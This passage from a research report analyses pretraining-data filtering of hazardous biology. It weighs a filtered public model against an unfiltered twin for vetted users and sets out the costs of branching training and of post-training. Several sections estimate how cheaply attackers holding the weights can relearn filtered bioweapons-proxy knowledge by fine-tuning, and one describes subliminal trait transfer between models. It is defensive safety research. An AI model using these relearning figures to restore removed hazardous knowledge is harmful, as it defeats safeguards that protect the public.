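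Prediction error could overstate the effect of token filtering, because the method interferes with predicting the very tokens it filters. The largest models therefore also answered medical exam questions and questions that the public commonly searches for. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of exam questions. In free-form answers, the models with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and document filtering reduced accuracy less. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named the bacterium and contaminated food, while one of the models with token filtering gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the cause.

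### Why larger twins are further apart

In the medical experiments, the slowdown grew with every increase in model size, for both kinds of filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with subjects that included cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They argue that a small model spends most of its training learning the general structure of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned that structure, so more of its improvement comes from learning facts about particular subjects. If it is filtered, it cannot learn those facts from the remaining text, so it falls further behind its unfiltered twin than a small model does.

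The pattern also appears in models that do not process language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins. One of their tests compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On all other proteins, both rose by 0.23.

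The filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The gap between twins can therefore widen even while the public model becomes more knowledgeable, and perhaps more dangerous, with every generation. For the two-model plan, this growing gap means that vetted users gain more from an unfiltered twin as models get larger. Equally important for the plan, the steady results outside the filtered subject suggest that general parity does not get harder to achieve with size.

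How much a vetted user gains also depends on their specialism. In the protein models, filtering did most of its damage to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models predicted best. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77 per cent of the total loss in sequence prediction among the better-sampled families. Scores on the mutation test fell by 0.34 for retroviruses and 0.02 for the influenza family. On that test, the unfiltered twin would have helped a retrovirus researcher a good deal but an influenza researcher hardly at all.

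### What happens to ordinary biology

Filtering has little effect on performance in subjects far from the filtered material. Roland and colleagues trained five models of 800 million parameters, each with different subjects filtered out, and their compute ratio on general text averaged 0.99, almost exactly at parity. In the protein experiments, the filtered models did slightly better than their unfiltered twins on one test of non-viral structure, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points at the two largest sizes.

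Filtering is more likely to harm knowledge of biology just outside the boundary. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly lowered the score for ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, neither that score nor their other measures of harmless ability fell significantly, though the mathematics results were noisy. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but did not affect other sciences or the humanities. They also varied the share of text removed between 3 and 50 per cent in 521-million-parameter models. When both methods reduced medical performance by the same amount, token filtering consistently harmed biology less than document filtering.

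O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to do more damage than it did. Their blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the training documents, most of them harmless, but this had little effect on most benchmark scores. In their plain-language account, they conclude that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards gave a less favourable account in a short public post. According to the post, the company found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what a model could do in those fields, and broader filters gave mixed results. The employee predicted that an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful for science. The post gives no figures, model sizes or test methods.

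O'Brien, replying in a personal capacity, asked whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the text it removed. He said that in his own project, replacing flagged documents with additional general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The published scores are consistent with this but do not prove it. Of the two models pretrained with the blocklist, the one that received replacement text in midtraining scored 44.8 on MMLU, and the one that did not scored 43.2. But the filter used with the replacement text removed only about half as many midtraining documents, which could account for the difference. Separating the two causes would take another pair of models, identical except for the replacement text.

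If replacement works, a public model that has received extra general biology may know more of it than an unfiltered twin trained on the original mixture. The twin would then be weaker in a subject its specialist users need. The developer can avoid this by giving both models the replacement text and adding the withheld text only to the twin's data. To keep the number of tokens equal, it would have to drop a little general web text from the twin's data.

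If the Anthropic account is right, the public model would be weak in ordinary biology, and students, teachers and most laboratory scientists would turn to the unfiltered one. The developer could then spread the cost of the second model over more users, but it would have to check many more people and trust them with the hazardous knowledge.

### How far apart identical runs land

Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models, because the initial weights and the order of documents are random and depend on a starting number called a seed. Filtering changes the order too, since removing a document usually changes which documents the training algorithm processes together. A gap between twins is evidence about the filter only if it is larger than the gap between two runs on the same data with different seeds.

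Few researchers have measured how much these results vary between training runs. Roland and colleagues trained each of their models below 2 billion parameters three times with different seeds, but trained their 2 and 5 billion parameter models only once. In one experiment at 800 million parameters, they labelled only half the training data, so the filter missed much of the text on the unwanted subjects. The filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, ±0.01 at 90 per cent confidence, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.01 or less. Individual test scores could vary much more, because this ratio averages over several subjects and is based on prediction error, which is a smoother measure than a count of right answers.

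Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and data, which they say lowers their confidence in comparisons between sizes. O'Brien and colleagues also published one model for each combination of filters, but their scores give a rough idea of the noise. Using the classifier in both stages removes less text than using the blocklist in pretraining and the classifier afterwards, so it should harm general knowledge less. However, the model with the lighter filter scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU. A difference of that size could come from chance in training or from some unexpected effect of the data.

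If scores on a test vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs on the same data has standard deviation √2 × σ. If σ is half a point, two models trained on identical data would differ by up to 1.4 points about 95 per cent of the time, so a developer with one filtered and one unfiltered model could not attribute a one-point gap to the filter. Training each model three times and comparing the averages would lower that margin to 0.8 points, but nobody is likely to pay for six frontier runs. A developer could estimate σ cheaply on small models, though it may not be the same for large ones.

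Users will notice a gap between the twins whatever its cause. The cause matters to the developer, who can fix a faulty data mixture before the next run but cannot prevent an unlucky seed.

### From small twins to frontier models

All of these twins are tiny by commercial standards. Grok 4 took about 20,000 times as much training compute as one of O'Brien's models. The 2026 studies used no larger models, with Roland and colleagues stopping at 5 billion parameters and Maiwald and colleagues at 3 billion. Rathi and Radford called for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters, and O'Brien has said that EleutherAI wants to study how filtering scales but lacks the computing power. Frontier developers could supply the missing evidence from their own records, but they have published little about their filtering.

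If the trend continued to frontier models, the twins would differ greatly in the filtered subject and hardly at all elsewhere. But the gap in the filtered subject may be smaller than the trend predicts. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that slip past a filter may be enough for them, and they may also infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. Anthropic says that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

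The stand-in subjects may exaggerate the gap too. Medicine makes up a large part of the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, so their unfiltered models trained on plenty of it. Detailed weapons biology is much rarer. An unfiltered model trained on only a little of it may not be far ahead of its filtered twin, so vetted users would have less reason to want the unfiltered one.

Nearly all the evidence consists of multiple-choice scores and prediction error. No published comparison of twins covers the work a virologist with vetted access would want a model to do, such as planning experiments, searching the literature and analysing results over many hours. Access to documents may narrow the gap considerably. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models were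 close to guessing without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when they had it. However, answering these questions with the abstract required only reading a paragraph that contained the answer.

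## Sharing most of the run and separating the models late

Small models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered perform almost equally outside the filtered subject, so a duplicate run uses most of its compute to reproduce capabilities the first model already has. Sharing the run and branching late means training those common capabilities only once.

### How the branch works

The developer saves a checkpoint of the filtered model at the end of midtraining. One copy goes straight to post-training and becomes the public model. The developer continues pretraining the other copy on the text the filter removed, then post-trains it separately for vetted users.

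A copy trained only on virology would get worse at other subjects, because the updates change weights that also hold its knowledge of law, code and grammar. Mixing in ordinary text, known as rehearsal, limits the damage. Roland and colleagues tested different mixes on very small models that wrote children's stories, using topics such as alien encounters in place of dangerous subjects. When they raised the proportion of ordinary stories and held total compute fixed, the compute ratio on ordinary stories rose from 0.82 to 0.90, while the ratio on the added topics fell from 1.06 to 0.90.

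A developer therefore has to balance general ability against depth in the withheld subject, and the best mixture of ordinary and added text seems to vary. When Roland and colleagues retrained all of a copy's weights, they used two parts ordinary text to one part added text in the story experiment and four to one in a more realistic experiment. Finding the right mixture for the specialist model will take some experiments, though researchers can run most of them on small models.

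A branch can match the public model's capabilities more closely than a duplicate run can. Two full runs can end a point or so apart on a test merely because they started from different random seeds. A branch starts from the public model's weights, so both models inherit the same random variation from the main run and can diverge only during the last few per cent of training.

The specialist version can be a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the filtered model, whose own weights stay frozen. A provider could keep one model in memory and switch the adapter on for vetted users. Roland and colleagues also tested this approach on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and a filtered model with a virology adapter performed much like one trained on virology from the start. But an adapter can hold less new knowledge than a full second copy of the model. Roland and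 colleagues point out that their tests favoured adapters because they added only small amounts of text, and that adapters may do worse after longer training.

### Why the shared part has to be the filtered one

Sharing the run in the reverse order works badly. If a developer trains one model on everything, copies it partway, and finishes the public copy on filtered text, that copy keeps knowledge from the early text that later training does not erase.

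Rathi and Radford switched on their token filter at different points in the training of models with up to 521 million parameters. When they left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective. A loss of that size would shrink a 300-fold slowdown to 30-fold.

Sharing the unfiltered part would also save less money than sharing the filtered part. If the models share 40 per cent of the run, the developer has to do the other 60 per cent twice, at an extra cost of $480 million for the $0.8 billion example run. Sharing the filtered part leaves only a few per cent to repeat, and the public model is never trained on the withheld text.

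This order also lets the developer release the public model first, keep the checkpoint from the end of midtraining, and build the specialist version only if enough vetted users ask for it. In the meantime, the developer has to guard the withheld text, because the filter has in effect gathered the corpus's most hazardous documents in one place.

### How much of the run the developer repeats

Both models have the same number of parameters, so each token costs the same to train on before and after the split. The repeated fraction *r* is then just the number of tokens in the continued pretraining divided by the number in the original run. Let *w* be the withheld text's share of the training data and *m* the number of ordinary tokens mixed in for each withheld one. For a single pass through the withheld text,

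$$r = w \times (1 + m)$$

If the withheld text is 2 per cent of the data and the developer mixes it one to one with ordinary text, *r* is 4 per cent, or $32 million on an $800 million run. Using OpenAI's share for *s*, the *s* × *r* rule implies that this would raise R&D compute spending by about 0.4 per cent. The second round of post-training would add to this cost.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and real filters remove between a very small share of the data and nearly a tenth of it. In the more realistic experiment by Roland and colleagues, each of the four subjects made up 0.25 per cent of the text. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of midtraining documents, though the classifier cleared about half of those flagged in midtraining. The table shows what each case would cost, treating shares of documents as shares of tokens.

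| Text given back to the copy | Ordinary tokens per withheld token | *r* | Cost on an $0.8 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow subject, 0.25% of the data | 4 | 1.2% | $10 million |
| Assumed case, 2% of the data | 1 | 4% | $32 million |
| Half of what the blocklist removed | 1 | 8.5% | $68 million |
| Everything the blocklist removed | 1 | 17% | $136 million |

A careless filter therefore makes the branch more expensive and deprives the public model of harmless text. The developer can save money by running a more accurate classifier over the removed documents and giving the copy only what the public model really lacks. But the branch might cost more than the table suggests, because detailed weapons biology is scarce and the copy may need several passes to learn it, and two passes double *r*.

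The developer could also split the models one stage earlier, before midtraining. It would run midtraining twice, including the withheld text the second time, so that the specialist model learned it alongside the best general material. Midtraining accounted for 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens used to train O'Brien and colleagues' models, or 9 per cent. On the example run, the earlier split would cost about $73 million, roughly twice as much as the assumed case, and the specialist model would train on the hazardous text in a mixture more like that of a normal run.

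### How much training puts the knowledge back

The formula gives the cost of showing the copy all the withheld text once. One pass may be too little or more than enough, depending on how fast a filtered model learns. Most of the evidence on this comes from security research in which investigators act as attackers who have the model's weights and try to undo the filtering. A developer would use the same kind of training to make the specialist version, so the results also show what that training costs.

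O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the withheld subject and reported substantial resistance throughout. Maiwald and colleagues cite this result but describe 300 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. On either reading, that is 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, and the same share of the $0.8 billion run would cost about $0.4 million. A developer that repeated 4 per cent of O'Brien's run would train the copy on 22 billion tokens, 73 times as many as in the test, so resistance that looks strong against an attacker with a small budget is little obstacle to a developer.

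In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery directly in protein models. They counted a filtered model as recovered once it predicted viral sequences as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Recovering a 3-billion-parameter model took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations), or 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, and cost $47 to $79. The original training took roughly 5,700 exaFLOP, so recovery used 0.25 to 0.4 per cent as much compute. The range is wide because they tested the largest model at only four points during recovery.

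Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that a filtered model needed much more additional training, relative to its original run, to catch up. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with and without the biology articles. To predict biology text as well as the unfiltered model, the filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology mixed with an equal amount of other articles. These 170 million tokens were 4.6 per cent of the original training. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the full text, so the filtered model caught up after seeing a little over 60 per cent as much biology as the filter had removed.

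At the other end of the scale, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Study | Model | What the model had to regain | Extra training | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
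| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, language | Prediction of medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, language | Proxy for bioweapons knowledge | Up to 300 million tokens | 0.05% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, protein | Prediction of viral sequences | 14 to 24 exaFLOP | 0.25–0.4% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, language | Prediction of Wikipedia's biology articles | 170 million tokens | 4.6% |

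These shares differ by a factor of about 9,000, and much of that difference probably comes from the text each study tested on. Glarou and Jaggi trained all their models on educational web pages and tested them on a collection of journal papers. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model had trained on that collection, so the filtered one could catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. Shilov and colleagues tested on the kind of article that the unfiltered model had trained on extensively, so the filtered model had more actual knowledge to learn.

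A developer who wants the branch to match a duplicate has the harder target, so 4.6 per cent is the safer figure for planning. But that figure comes from the smallest of these models, and all of biology is a far broader subject than a hazard filter would normally remove.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share. Different set-ups may partly explain the disagreement. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the same amount of relearning was a smaller fraction of the run, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same 315 billion tokens. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models improved faster with each step of relearning but had a larger gap to close, because filtering had reduced their performance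 more.

### Making relearning expensive for everyone

Someone who steals the public model's weights, or downloads them if the developer has published them, can attempt the same training that produces the specialist version. Researchers who want filtering to protect open models therefore try to make relearning as expensive as possible. Each success also makes it more expensive for the developer to train the specialist version from the public model.

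Better filters already have this effect. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed almost nine times as many tokens to relearn medicine when the filter had replaced individual medical tokens with placeholders as when it had removed whole documents.

Glarou and Jaggi went further by suppressing the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, their algorithm took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. At a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered model's level, more than 20 times as many as after filtering alone. This multiple grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 4, 14 and then 20. General text prediction worsened very little. Error on biology questions rose somewhat more than under filtering alone, which would matter for a public model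 meant to keep ordinary biology knowledge.

How much a 20-fold increase would matter to the developer depends on which of the earlier estimates is closer to the truth. Twenty times O'Brien's 300 million tokens is 6 billion, or 1.1 per cent of the run, which is well within a budget of 4 per cent. Twenty times the 4.6 per cent from the Wikipedia experiment is 92 per cent, which would make the branch cost almost as much as a duplicate. No one has published a test of suppression on a subject that broad or on a model larger than a billion parameters.

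The attacker's cost rises by the same factor, but from a low base. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of O'Brien's relearning test costs about $50 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. Twenty times that is $1,000, which would stop few determined people. For a model the size of Grok 4, the same share of training would cost about $9 million, a much more serious obstacle. Suppression may therefore be worth most for the largest models, where the developer's branch is also most expensive in absolute terms.

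The developer has some advantages over the attacker. It already holds the withheld text, sorted and labelled, while an attacker has to find and clean a substitute. The developer also has earlier checkpoints. Glarou and Jaggi tried starting suppression 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training, and later starts made relearning harder still. A developer who suppressed only from the 60 per cent point could build the specialist model from a checkpoint saved just before then. But repeating the remaining 40 per cent of the run would cost $320 million in the example, far more than 20 times O'Brien's figure.

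An attacker who wants a single piece of dangerous knowledge can accept a model that gets worse at everything else. The developer needs a specialist model that also writes code and runs statistics as well as the public one, so it includes ordinary text in the training mixture and cares about every point lost on other tasks.

This conflict is most serious for companies that publish their weights, since anyone can then try to make the model relearn the hazardous knowledge. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers needs protection against relearning only if the weights are stolen. It could reasonably skip suppression and rely on filtering and security, which would keep the branch cheap.

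### Whether knowledge added late is as good

A branch could match a duplicate's prediction error on virology and still be less capable in the field, for instance if knowledge learned late in training connects less well with what the model learned earlier. Direct comparisons so far are mostly reassuring.

Roland and colleagues tested late separation at 800 million parameters. They trained a shared model on general text, then trained four copies of it, each on 40 million tokens from one subject plus four times as much general text. On both their subject and general text, the copies performed about as well as separately trained models that had seen the subject from the beginning. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, so the copies could not have caught up just by learning what a paper looks like.

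In the story experiment, the copies did better on their added topics than models that had seen those topics throughout, with a compute ratio of 1.03 against 0.96. They did worse on ordinary stories, at 0.87 against 0.96, but shorter training explains this more simply than forgetting does. Roland and colleagues gave the shared model and its four copies no more total compute than one ordinary run. If the topics were about equally common, the four copies together used a quarter of that compute, and each had completed only about 81 per cent of a normal run by the end. A developer who finishes the public model first and gives the branch its own additional compute would avoid this problem.

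Adding adapters to a filtered model may work slightly less well than training on all the data. In a single run at 200 million parameters, a filtered model with adapters reached a compute ratio of 0.90 on the added subjects, compared with 1 for a model trained on everything.

Maiwald and colleagues trained a recovered protein model and an unfiltered one on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with new measurements, the two ended within 0.001 of each other for viral proteins and within 0.005 for others. A model that was still filtered ended 0.063 behind the unfiltered one on viral proteins after the same training. Knowledge added late therefore supported further learning about as well as knowledge learned early. This matters for a specialist model, which still has to go through post-training after the branch.

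Those models also needed less data to learn about viral proteins late. Viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8 per cent of the entries in the training data, so an unfiltered model would have processed about 15 billion tokens of them if they were of average length. The filtered models caught up after training on less than a tenth of that amount. A model that already understands proteins in general presumably has less to learn from each new family.

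At 650 million parameters, however, recovery raised the error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats (the unit of prediction error), more than the 0.008 by which filtering had changed it. It reduced the error on viral proteins by far more, between 0.36 and 0.44 nats. Maiwald and colleagues trained only on the removed sequences, so mixing in others might have prevented some of the damage. Recovery was also uneven, and on some individual mutation tests the models were still up to 0.136 short at the end.

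Earlier research suggests two risks in adding a subject late in training. Roland and colleagues cite work in which adding a subject in a separate later stage eroded what a model had already learned, while mixing it in from the start did not. Shilov and colleagues cite two 2024 studies as evidence that training on a subject after pretraining may be less effective than including it in pretraining. Roland and colleagues saw little of either effect, but they expect that either could appear with a larger share of added text or with repeated passes through it. A developer trying to teach a large model a scarce subject thoroughly might well need both a larger share and repeated passes.

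Separating the models late could also leave the unfiltered one weaker in neighbouring subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology articles also set the model back in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, by the equivalent of 7 per cent of its training compute. A branch, unlike a duplicate, starts with that deficit. Training on the withheld text may reduce it, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

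### Two models from a single run

Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking produces both models without branching the training run. Like GRAM, it confines hazardous knowledge to reserved weights, which the developer removes from the public copy. Text labelled as hazardous changes only those weights, and the algorithm switches them off for some of the ordinary text so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

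In the Wikipedia experiment, the public version predicted general text about as well as a normal model trained with 5 to 6 per cent less compute. On an $800 million run, that much compute would cost $40 million to $48 million, slightly more than the 4 per cent branch, and the lost performance affects the model that most people use.

The specialist version can lose much more capability. With the strictest separation, its knowledge of biology only matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 15 per cent of the compute, which would make it useless to a biologist. When Shilov and colleagues let the two parts share more weights, that figure rose to 70 per cent. But the public version then retained as much biology as an unfiltered model trained with 12 per cent of the compute, compared with 5 per cent after ordinary filtering.

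Masking handles unwanted text that the labels miss better than a late branch does, because that text still mostly changes the reserved weights. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the public version about as much as 965,000 would have taught a normal model. With a late branch, both copies learn from any unwanted text that the filter misses.

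GRAM seems to reduce the trade-off. At 800 million parameters, it roughly matched separate filtered models on general text, the subjects it kept and those it removed. But with either method, the developer has to commit to it before the main run begins and train its flagship model in an unfamiliar way.

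## Repeating post-training for the second model

Branching the specialist model from the public one late in pretraining lets the developer avoid most of a second pretraining run, but the specialist model still needs its own post-training. Post-training can use more compute than pretraining, so the specialist model's cost depends heavily on how much post-training work the developer can reuse from the public model.

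### What the developer can reuse

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes three main post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, software checks whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running code the model wrote. Developers go through many rounds, and in each one the model writes new answers for a judge to score. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests.

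| Part of post-training | The developer can reuse | Each model needs its own |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and example answers | Weight updates |
| Preference training | Prompts and the judge | Answers, scores and weight updates |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, software environments and graders | Attempts, grades and weight updates |
| Safety training | Shared rules and attack prompts | Refusal examples for the withheld subject, weight updates |
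| Evaluation | Tests and the software that runs them | Test results |

Engineers can reuse most of the human work because they have already written the tasks and debugged the graders, but they have to repeat most of the computing. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the weights and evaluating rewards, and a second model needs all three. Even an existing grader has to run again on every new attempt, which takes a lot of compute if the grader is a large model.

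A specialist model that starts with different strengths will learn from different parts of the task list, even if both models are given the same tasks. In GRPO, the method Wilhelm studied, a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the attempts that did better than the rest, so it learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails.

### The cost of rerunning everything

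The safest course is to run all of post-training again on the specialist model. This also makes it possible to train the model on tasks in the withheld subject, which the public model's post-training would leave out.

Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide a final run's compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore took more than half of the combined compute, though a specialised coding model may be unusual. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains.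 This shows how much developers rely on post-training, but not what share of the compute it takes.

Research has not settled how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pretraining is the better use of a small budget and that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls.

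The split matters a great deal for a late branch. Let *q* be post-training's share of the cost of a final run, *c* the fraction of pretraining that the developer repeats, and *k* the fraction of post-training that it repeats. The fraction of the whole run that it repeats is then

$$r = (1 - q) \times c + q \times k$$

In the table, *c* is 4 per cent, as in the earlier example of a late branch. The last column applies if the developer can transfer post-training to the second model for a tenth of the original cost.

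| Post-training's share of the cost, *q* | *r* with a full rerun | *r* at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 52% | 7% |
| 78% | 79% | 9% |

The 78 per cent figure comes from the earlier cost example, in which reinforcement learning took half of the operations at 10 per cent utilisation. In that case, branching late and rerunning post-training costs only about a fifth less than a full duplicate. The cost of a late branch therefore depends mainly on *k*.

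The run may be smaller than the trend in frontier training suggests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 and less than a fiftieth of the 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that the trend implies for the largest runs of late 2026. But a few Claude models could have used much more, and a developer would be most likely to duplicate its flagship, which may be one of them.

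### Adding the weight difference

Post-training changes a model's weights, and a developer can record the change by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Adding that difference to another model takes almost no computing:

$$\text{specialist model} \approx \text{specialist base} + (\text{public model} - \text{public base})$$

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the changes that post-training had made to the weights of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and added them to the 3.1 base, the model before post-training. This raised the base's score on a test of following instructions from 36.4 to 83.3 per cent, above the 80.5 of Meta's own post-trained 3.1. On competition mathematics it reached only 29.9, against 50.3 for Meta's version. The post-trained 3.0 had scored 28.8 on the same test, so the newer base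 seems to have gained little more than the older model's skill.

In a more controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then transferred the resulting weight changes from one checkpoint to another. The table gives the final checkpoint's accuracy on school-level word problems after they added each checkpoint's changes to it. The final checkpoint scored 65.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 75.5 per cent after it was fine-tuned directly.

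| Checkpoint that supplied the difference | Difference added | Difference added, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the way through pretraining | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| Two thirds of the way through pretraining | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| End of pretraining | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Halfway through midtraining | 77.1 | 77.2 |

A difference taken from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than retraining, while one from a distant checkpoint ruined the model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to linear connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if averaging their weights in any proportion produces a model that performs about as well as they do. A change that improves one of them then tends to improve the other.

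A late branch probably meets this condition, because its base is only a few per cent of a training run away from the public one. Independently trained twins probably do not, because their units are arranged differently. Renumbering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a neural network's behaviour unchanged, so separate runs end up with different orders. Unit 812 might respond to dates in one model and to chemical names in the other. The two models also learn somewhat different features. A change that strengthens a useful connection in the public model would therefore alter an unrelated one in its twin. Lin and colleagues did not test separate runs, but if an early checkpoint from the same run is too distant, a twin is unlikely to do better.

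*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a possible remedy called re-basin, which realigns the weight changes from fine-tuning to fit the new model before adding them. The method needs no retraining or extra data. It can correct for units being in a different order, but not for a feature that the other model never learned.

The differences can also provide a better starting point for further training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the combined models further, all of them outperformed models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, even those that the transfer had ruined. The combined models they tracked during training also improved faster. A developer could add the public model's difference to the specialist base, then run a shorter round of reinforcement learning to repair what the transfer damaged. It is unknown how short that round could be for a frontier model, since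 these controlled tests used supervised training on mathematics, not long reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

Lin and colleagues were also able to transfer the effects of preference training and reinforcement learning between versions. This matters because a developer wants to copy the public model's coding skill but not its refusal to discuss virology. If safety training is a separate, later stage, the developer can leave it out of the difference and train the specialist model's refusals from scratch. The transfer should only go from the public model to the specialist one, because a difference taken from the specialist model's post-training could contain withheld knowledge in a form that no text filter can inspect.

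### Training the specialist model on the public model's outputs

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The two models do not need compatible weights, so the method works for independently trained twins as well as for a late branch. In its simplest form, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it. The developer can reuse the public model's successful attempts from reinforcement learning, so most of this text already exists.

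In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides a training signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may provide only one reward for a long attempt. Both models have to run throughout training, but the student should need far fewer attempts than with reinforcement learning.

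A developer who trains the specialist model to imitate the public one has to leave the withheld subject out of that training. The public model answers virology questions badly, and a specialist model that imitates those answers will learn to answer badly too. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with languages in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both were trained further on Korean, however, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, because its knowledge of Korean was still in the weights.

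Careless distillation would hide the specialist model's expertise but not destroy it, which is reassuring for developers of that model. For the same reason, a developer cannot make a safe public model by training a copy of the specialist model to act like a filtered one.

Lee and colleagues found that a student with random initial weights avoids this problem, because it learns the behaviour it can observe but not the suppressed knowledge. They also developed a version that takes less compute, called UNDO, which suppresses a capability in a trained model, partly scrambles its weights, and repairs the damage by distillation. On small models, its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the compute of training on filtered data. A developer could use UNDO to derive the public model from the unfiltered one, but it would take many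 times the compute of a late branch, which needs 4 per cent. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO also lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5 per cent on average, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the small amount of distillation their compute budget allowed.

### How withheld knowledge could leak back

A developer might also want to use the specialist model's outputs to train the next public model. Its vetted users will produce transcripts of difficult scientific work, which would make good training material, but those transcripts could contain the knowledge the filter removed.

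The developer can run its hazard filter on these transcripts, but even a small error rate could matter. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. A project like the 950-agent search that Sacra describes, with 210 million tokens, would supply that many if the filter missed one token in 2,100. However, Glarou and Jaggi's figure is the most alarming one published. If a model needed 300 million tokens, the largest amount O'Brien and colleagues tried, even the project's entire output would be too little.

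A less obvious danger is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires traits from text that has no visible connection with them. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers came to prefer the same animal, provided that it shared the teacher's base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that traits related to the teacher's can also pass to the student.

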